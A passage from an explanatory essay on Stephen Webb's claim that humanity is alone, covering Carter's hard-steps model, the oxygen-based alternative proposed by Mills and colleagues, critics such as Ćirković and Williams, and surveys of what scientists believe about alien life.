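- If it usually takes much less time than a star lives, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.
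- If it usually takes about as long as a star lives, the match is an odd coincidence.
- If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late.

Carter chose the last possibility. He attributed the long average time to hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are n hard steps, each with an average waiting time τ, and the planet is habitable for a time T. If τ is much longer than T, the chance of completing all the steps is roughly

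P ≈ (T/τ)ⁿ / n!

Since this chance rises steeply with time, the planets that succeed usually do so near the end of their habitable time, with 1/(n + 1) of it left on average. Carter thought the Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years, so he allowed only one or two hard steps. In later models it has about one billion years left, which means we arrived after 4.6 of 5.6 billion years, with 18% of the time remaining. This is close to the average of 17% for five hard steps.

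A popular list of steps to intelligent life also has five entries: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) report that the gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Carter's model predicts this fairly even spacing because, on a planet where every step succeeded in time, a step that usually takes a trillion years will have taken about as long as one that usually takes 50 billion. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued from the timing of evolutionary transitions that intelligent life is rare, but they left out the origin of animals because multicellular life has evolved many times.

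But Webb's conclusion depends on how hard the steps are, and we can't infer that from their spacing if the spacing looks the same however hard they are. Suppose all 300 million Kepler planets stay habitable as long as the Earth does. If each of five steps takes on average ten times that long, about one planet in 13 million completes them all, and the Galaxy should produce about 23 civilizations. If each step takes 100 times as long, the expected number of civilizations is about 1/4,000, and we are almost certainly alone. Both cases fit Carter's model.

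### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. They offer an alternative to Carter's model, though they don't claim to have disproved it. In their account, evolution was quick whenever conditions on Earth allowed it, and humans arrived late because the planet became suitable for them late. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88%. Complex cells need at most 0.4%, but the air had almost no oxygen until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago.

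Oxygen can't explain all the delays. It may have been plentiful enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, although geologists disagree about this. It also doesn't explain Carter's coincidence, because we can still ask why oxygen took about as long to build up as the Earth stays habitable. If it takes longer than that on most planets, the rise of oxygen is itself a hard step, and complex life is rare for a geological reason. Mills and colleagues accept this possibility. They think oxygen would eventually build up once photosynthesis had evolved, and that this might happen faster on some planets than it did on Earth.

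They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were really unique. Plants get their chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, from an ancient merger with a bacterium. Biologists long considered that merger unique, until they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had made a similar one independently about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it. Complex cells might likewise have originated several times, with only one lineage surviving.

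An easy step may also happen only once because the first species to take it stops others from following. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris calls this "incumbency": species already established in a way of life are hard to displace. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later, and the oxygen it eventually released would have ruined the chemistry that life needed to start. A single origin is therefore poor evidence that a step was difficult, though these explanations don't show that the steps were easy, and nobody has yet identified a second origin of complex cells.

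### Crows, octopuses and telescopes

Webb's case depends on intelligence being rare even where there are animals. He points out that only one branch of life on Earth, ours, has evolved high intelligence. "We don't know if intelligence is a winning evolutionary strategy," he told Scoles in *The Lonely Universe*. Cyanobacteria, for example, have survived for 3.5 billion years without it.

Moore takes the opposite view. Large brains or clever behaviour have evolved in octopuses, crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants and apes, and he concludes that intelligence will eventually evolve on a planet with breathable air. Conway Morris, too, is known for arguing that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions, including intelligence.

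Webb answers with a point from the astronomer Charles Lineweaver. A graph of brain size along the line that leads to humans will always rise, just as a graph of nose length along the line that leads to elephants will. To learn whether evolution favours intelligence, we have to look at lines that had already separated from ours. Birds are evidence that it does. Their last common ancestor with us lived about 310 million years ago and had a small brain, yet crows can now solve abstract puzzles, using a part of the brain built quite differently from ours. Octopuses are stronger evidence, since the ancestor we share with them was probably a tiny worm. Webb objects that these animals are not fully independent cases, because they all inherited the same basic genes, which life on another planet would not have. A mouse gene, for example, can direct the growth of a fly's eye.

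Evolution on Earth therefore seems fairly likely to produce problem-solving animals, but none of Moore's examples has developed science. Mills and colleagues think the gap may be smaller than it looks, because other animals have most of the abilities behind technology, including tool use, communication and learning from one another. Webb replies that the Neanderthals made good stone tools for more than 100,000 years but hardly improved them.

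Only one species on Earth has built a telescope, but this is weak evidence that the ability to build one is hard to evolve. The first species to do so will always find that no other has, even if several more would have followed within 50 million years. The long wait for the first telescope is better evidence. Animals have had plenty of oxygen for 400 million years, so it is unlikely that they usually develop technology within a few million years.

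We can't learn much more than that from one planet. If animals on a planet like ours have 1.4 billion years to develop technology (400 million so far and a billion to come), Webb's estimate that one planet in 10,000 gets from complex life to a civilization implies an average wait of 14 trillion years. The Earth's history is compatible with that, but also with an average wait of one billion years, in which case about three-quarters of such planets would produce a civilization.

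Astronomers may be able to test the earlier steps by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step. Moore warns that oxygen is not a sure sign of life, because starlight can split water vapour high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen can then escape and leave oxygen behind. He thinks this could happen on planets orbiting young red dwarfs.

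## What reviewers and other scientists made of the answer

The evidence about planets and life is compatible with Webb's conclusion but doesn't establish it, so whether to accept it is largely a matter of judgement. Most reviewers praised his book highly, but few said they agreed with its last chapter.

### Praise for the book

Springer, the book's publisher, quotes reviews of the first edition from thirteen outlets. All are favourable, as expected of a publisher's selection, and nearly all the praise is for Webb's survey of other people's solutions. Jill Tarter, a leading SETI astronomer, wrote in *Science* that readers would find "much to agree with, and much to argue about". Only William Sheehan, in the astronomy magazine *Mercury*, came close to accepting Webb's conclusion that we are alone, calling the book "a little sad if he is right, as I'm afraid he might be".

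The second edition also did well with *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, whose reviewer ranked it among the best books ever written on extraterrestrial intelligence, citing its clear arguments and hundreds of notes. That recommends the book as a reference work, and a librarian could follow the recommendation without any opinion on whether we are alone. Alexander Cendrowski, reviewing the same edition for the *Journal of Science Fiction* in 2017, noticed that its arrangement favours Webb's own answer. Webb ends most of the earlier entries by saying that he isn't convinced, so anyone who reads the book in order sees him doubt most of the rival answers before reaching "They don't exist".

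### Ćirković's review

The astronomer Milan Ćirković made the most detailed criticisms, in a 2005 review for *Origins of Life and Evolution of Biospheres*. He thought the field badly needed a survey like Webb's, and he commended Webb for preferring explanations that don't depend on what aliens want. But Webb's own solution didn't persuade him. He called it "a bit of an anticlimax" and compared it to a murder mystery in which the killer turns out to be the butler who found the body, because everyone else has an alibi. He also thought it was a "patchwork quilt" that made too many assumptions and explained too little.

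Webb's argument by elimination works only if he ruled out the rival answers fairly, and Ćirković thought he had dismissed some of them too easily. One was the "berserker" solution, in which self-replicating probes destroy other civilizations. In 1983 the physicist and novelist David Brin had judged it one of only two fully satisfactory answers. Webb took his version from Fred Saberhagen's novels, and Ćirković said that most of Webb's objections don't apply to Brin's version.

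Ćirković also found Webb inconsistent about luck. Webb had written that the world's population would level off "if we are lucky", yet he called luck "a poor sort of explanation" for the Earth's escape from nearby supernovae. Ćirković replied that observers can only look back on a lucky history. If disasters sterilized 99 planets in 100 before intelligence could evolve, anyone asking about the risk would still live on a planet that had escaped. Our survival therefore needs no special explanation and doesn't show that the Galaxy is safe. Webb has since made a similar point on The Jim Rutt Show, where he warned against inferring from past mass extinctions that life is resilient, since nobody could look back on an extinction that had killed everything.

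Webb thanks Ćirković in the preface to the 2015 edition but acted on only some of the criticisms. The rewritten last chapter is more unified because it rests on the single idea that we are searching for ourselves, but it still assumes a lot about what technology requires.

Webb did not correct most of the other faults. Ćirković had complained that three of the solutions were really one: the zoo scenario, the "interdict" scenario (in which advanced civilizations have put the Earth off limits) and the idea that aliens don't want to communicate. They are still separate entries. Webb also still discusses the dangers of the Galaxy under "They don't exist", although Ćirković had objected that gamma-ray bursts, if they set life back across the whole Galaxy, could leave thousands of civilizations at about our stage. Ćirković had also thought some solutions too silly to include, such as the suggestion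 that permanent cloud hides the stars from everyone else. Webb kept that one, and told Rutt he had included it because he comes from a cloudy place. He then suggested a related but more serious possibility, that chemical rockets might be too weak to reach space from a planet a few times heavier than the Earth.

### Is the Earth too special?

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, objected more broadly to every answer that makes the Earth exceptional. Such answers require us to give up Copernicanism, also called the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that nothing is special about our planet or our position as observers. He thinks we should give up something else first.

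Ćirković's argument starts from Charles Lineweaver's estimate that the median age of the Galaxy's Earth-like planets is 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion more than the Earth's. Settling the Galaxy would take only 1 to 100 million years. If the Earth is typical and evolution elsewhere proceeds at a similar, steady pace, much older civilizations should have reached us long ago. Ćirković proposes dropping the assumption of a steady pace, since geologists already accept that sudden catastrophes shaped life on Earth. He suggests that events such as gamma-ray bursts repeatedly reset evolution over much of the Galaxy, and that as they become less frequent, many planets reach our stage at about the same time. The Earth would then still be typical, although we would be living at an unusual time in the Galaxy's history.

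Webb can reply by appealing to the observation selection effect. If only one planet in the Galaxy has observers, they all live there, so their position isn't surprising. Ćirković accepts part of this. He points out that a random location would almost certainly be in the empty space between galaxies, so Copernicanism has to allow for selection effects. With that allowance, it means assuming that we are typical observers, and we can't infer from that how many planets have observers. The reply therefore answers the objection but doesn't support Webb's conclusion. Webb treats mediocrity as a rule of thumb that has served science well but may be wrong in this case.

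Ćirković adapts another argument from the historian of science Iris Fry. Suppose someone believes that life began naturally but puts the chance of this at one in 10^100. A creationist can answer that nobody is entitled to be that certain there was no creator. Ćirković thinks the same reply works against anyone who treats intelligence as an astronomically improbable accident.

This is a problem only if the chance of a planet producing a civilization is extremely small. If one planet in 100 trillion produces a civilization, we are almost certainly alone in a Galaxy of a trillion planets. Yet 500 billion such galaxies would contain about five billion civilizations, so ours would need no special explanation. Webb's comparison with Graham's number is more vulnerable to this problem, because at those odds even one civilization in the observable universe would be extremely unlikely.

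In his 2018 book *The Great Silence*, Ćirković went further and argued that progress in astrobiology has left Rare Earth answers with almost no credibility. That is hard to reconcile with Sandberg and colleagues' judgement that the rate at which life starts is uncertain by tens of orders of magnitude. The astronomer Jason Wright, who reviewed the book, thought Ćirković had assumed without justification that some ancient civilizations would by now dominate the Galaxy's energy use, and that we would have noticed. Wright thinks we have hardly begun to search. If he is right, Webb's answer also has less to explain, because so limited a search could have missed other civilizations.

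The astronomers Ćirković and Wright both use Webb's book as a guide to the subject and pay little attention to his own solution. In a 2009 paper, Ćirković cites the book as a detailed review of the paradox and mentions Webb's criticism of the zoo scenario. Wright describes it as an accessible book for a popular audience.

### Rare and short-lived civilizations

Williams agrees with Webb that complex animals are much rarer than simple life, and technological species much rarer still. But he can't believe that ours is the only civilization to have arisen among billions of stars, and his answer to Fermi's question is "not here now". He admits that his disbelief is "purely a matter of subjective opinion".

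He bases this on his calculation that if 100,000 civilizations each lasted 1,000 years, the Galaxy would be empty about 95% of the time. He spreads them over two billion years because the average star is about that much older than the Sun, so a new civilization appears every 20,000 years on average. Williams imagines a film of the Galaxy in which every civilization is a flash of light. When the film is played fast, flashes appear everywhere, but at a slower speed they usually appear one at a time, with long gaps between them.

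Signals that keep travelling after their senders have died out don't improve our chances of hearing from someone. A civilization's broadcasts take only 1,000 years to pass the Earth, however far they have travelled, so we would still be in range of a signal about 5% of the time.

Williams expects civilizations to be short-lived because any species able to send signals between stars can also destroy itself, through war or by ruining its environment. He adds that a planet may get only one chance, because the first civilization uses up the easily reached ores and fuels, and its successors would need advanced technology to extract the rest.

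On this view, Webb is probably right that nobody else is out there now but wrong about the Galaxy's history. But if civilizations last 20,000 years on average, the expected number at any moment rises to one. Ćirković also objects to self-destruction as an explanation because it would have to happen separately on planet after planet. Webb objects to the sociological answers for a similar reason.

Others have come closer to Webb's position. In Centauri Dreams' *Alone in the Cosmos?* (2024), the science writer Paul Gilster discussed a book by Louis Friedman that takes a similar view, and summed up his own view as "Life is all over the place, but intelligent life is vanishingly rare". Gilster also reported that Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, by contrast, favor the zoo scenario, which Webb considers untestable. They see a lot wrong with it but think it explains the silence better than anything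 else does.

### What scientists believe

Webb has remarked that biologists doubt the existence of alien intelligence more than physicists do. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference of this kind. In early 2024 they asked scientists by email how far they agreed that extraterrestrial life probably exists somewhere in the universe. Of 1,176 astrobiologists, 521 replied, and 86.6% of those agreed. Of 1,397 scientists in other fields, 534 replied, and 88.4% of those agreed.

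Vickers and colleagues found no significant difference between physicists and biologists, and concluded that the data don't support the stereotype. This counts against Webb's remark but doesn't refute it, because they asked only astrobiologists about intelligent aliens, and biologists who choose that field may be more hopeful about aliens than biologists in general.

The astrobiologists were less sure about complex life and intelligence. Of those who answered, 67.4% agreed that organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria probably exist somewhere. For organisms at least as intelligent as humans, 58.2% agreed, 10.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Fewer than four in ten of the astrobiologists contacted answered each question.

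The statement covered the whole universe, so the 58.2% who agreed with it were not necessarily disagreeing with Webb. His 2002 count leaves one civilization in our Galaxy. If 500 billion other galaxies are like ours, that implies about 500 billion civilizations, so anyone who accepted the count would have to agree with the statement. The statement also concerned intelligence, and a species could be as intelligent as we are without building a radio telescope.

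Agreement fell by 19 percentage points between basic and complex life, and by 9 between complex and intelligent life. Vickers and colleagues infer that astrobiologists consider the step to complex life the bigger leap. In Webb's count it is the smaller one, because one living planet in 40 develops complex life and only one in 10,000 of those produces a civilization. But levels of agreement don't measure how hard the steps are. Someone who thinks that intelligence arises on one planet in a trillion can still be confident that it exists somewhere.

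Opinion is not evidence about the Galaxy either. One of the paper's referees said the evidence for life elsewhere is effectively zero. Vickers and colleagues disagreed because they count indirect evidence, but they claimed only "moderate confidence", and only for basic life.

Later surveys suggest that the optimism doesn't come from any reported discovery. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, polled astrobiologists after two announcements in 2025. Only 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, and 15.1% agreed that they had probably found traces of ancient life in a rock on Mars. Most astrobiologists must therefore believe in alien life for more general reasons. One of those reasons may be the number of planets, but Webb disputes that reasoning, and the number of people who accept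 it can't show whether it is sound.

### Webb's later views, and what would follow

When Webb spoke to Rutt in August 2024, he was still collecting solutions and said he had enough for a third edition with a hundred. One of the new solutions, from the Japanese astrophysicist Tomonori Totani, would make the origin of life extraordinarily rare. It assumes that life began with RNA, a simpler relative of DNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, and a chain may need about 40 units to copy itself. There are 4^40, or about 10^24, possible chains of that length, and Webb compared this with the 10^22 stars in the observable universe. If the right chain has to form by chance alone, he said, life might arise only in a universe far larger than the part we can see.

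The comparison with stars is misleading, because many RNA chains can form on a planet at once. About 22 kilograms of RNA would contain 10^24 chains of 40 units. The difficulty would have to be in making chains that long at all, or in how few of them can copy themselves. Webb said he was not claiming that the idea is likely, and that other researchers think life starts easily.

Webb admitted that when he wrote the first edition, part of him expected to be exposed as "the world's most stupid man", because Frank Drake was predicting that searchers would soon find evidence of aliens. If we are alone, he said, humanity has "a huge moral responsibility", because we are the only part of the universe that has come to know itself. He thinks we must make sure we survive, and he expects the next few decades to be dangerous.

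This goes beyond his case for an empty Galaxy, because if other galaxies have civilizations, our extinction would not end the universe's knowledge of itself. The argument also assumes that this knowledge is so valuable that we have a duty to preserve it. Rutt argued more cautiously that until we know whether anyone else exists, we should act as if nobody does. His version does not require Webb to be right, because even a modest chance that we are alone makes our extinction a greater potential loss.

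Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in his foreword to the 2015 edition of Webb's book that if the Earth's biosphere is unique, people searching for aliens will be disappointed, but humans could be less "cosmically modest". Life from here could spread through the Galaxy, and the Earth might then be the most important place in it. Rees thinks we know too little to say whether intelligent aliens are likely.

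David Brandt-Erichsen, who reviewed the first edition for the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, asked whether being alone would strengthen any obligation to build a spacefaring civilization. A duty to survive doesn't necessarily include a duty to expand, but Webb connects the two because a species that lives on several planets is harder to wipe out. He told Rutt, however, that a self-sustaining settlement is "not something that we can do soon".
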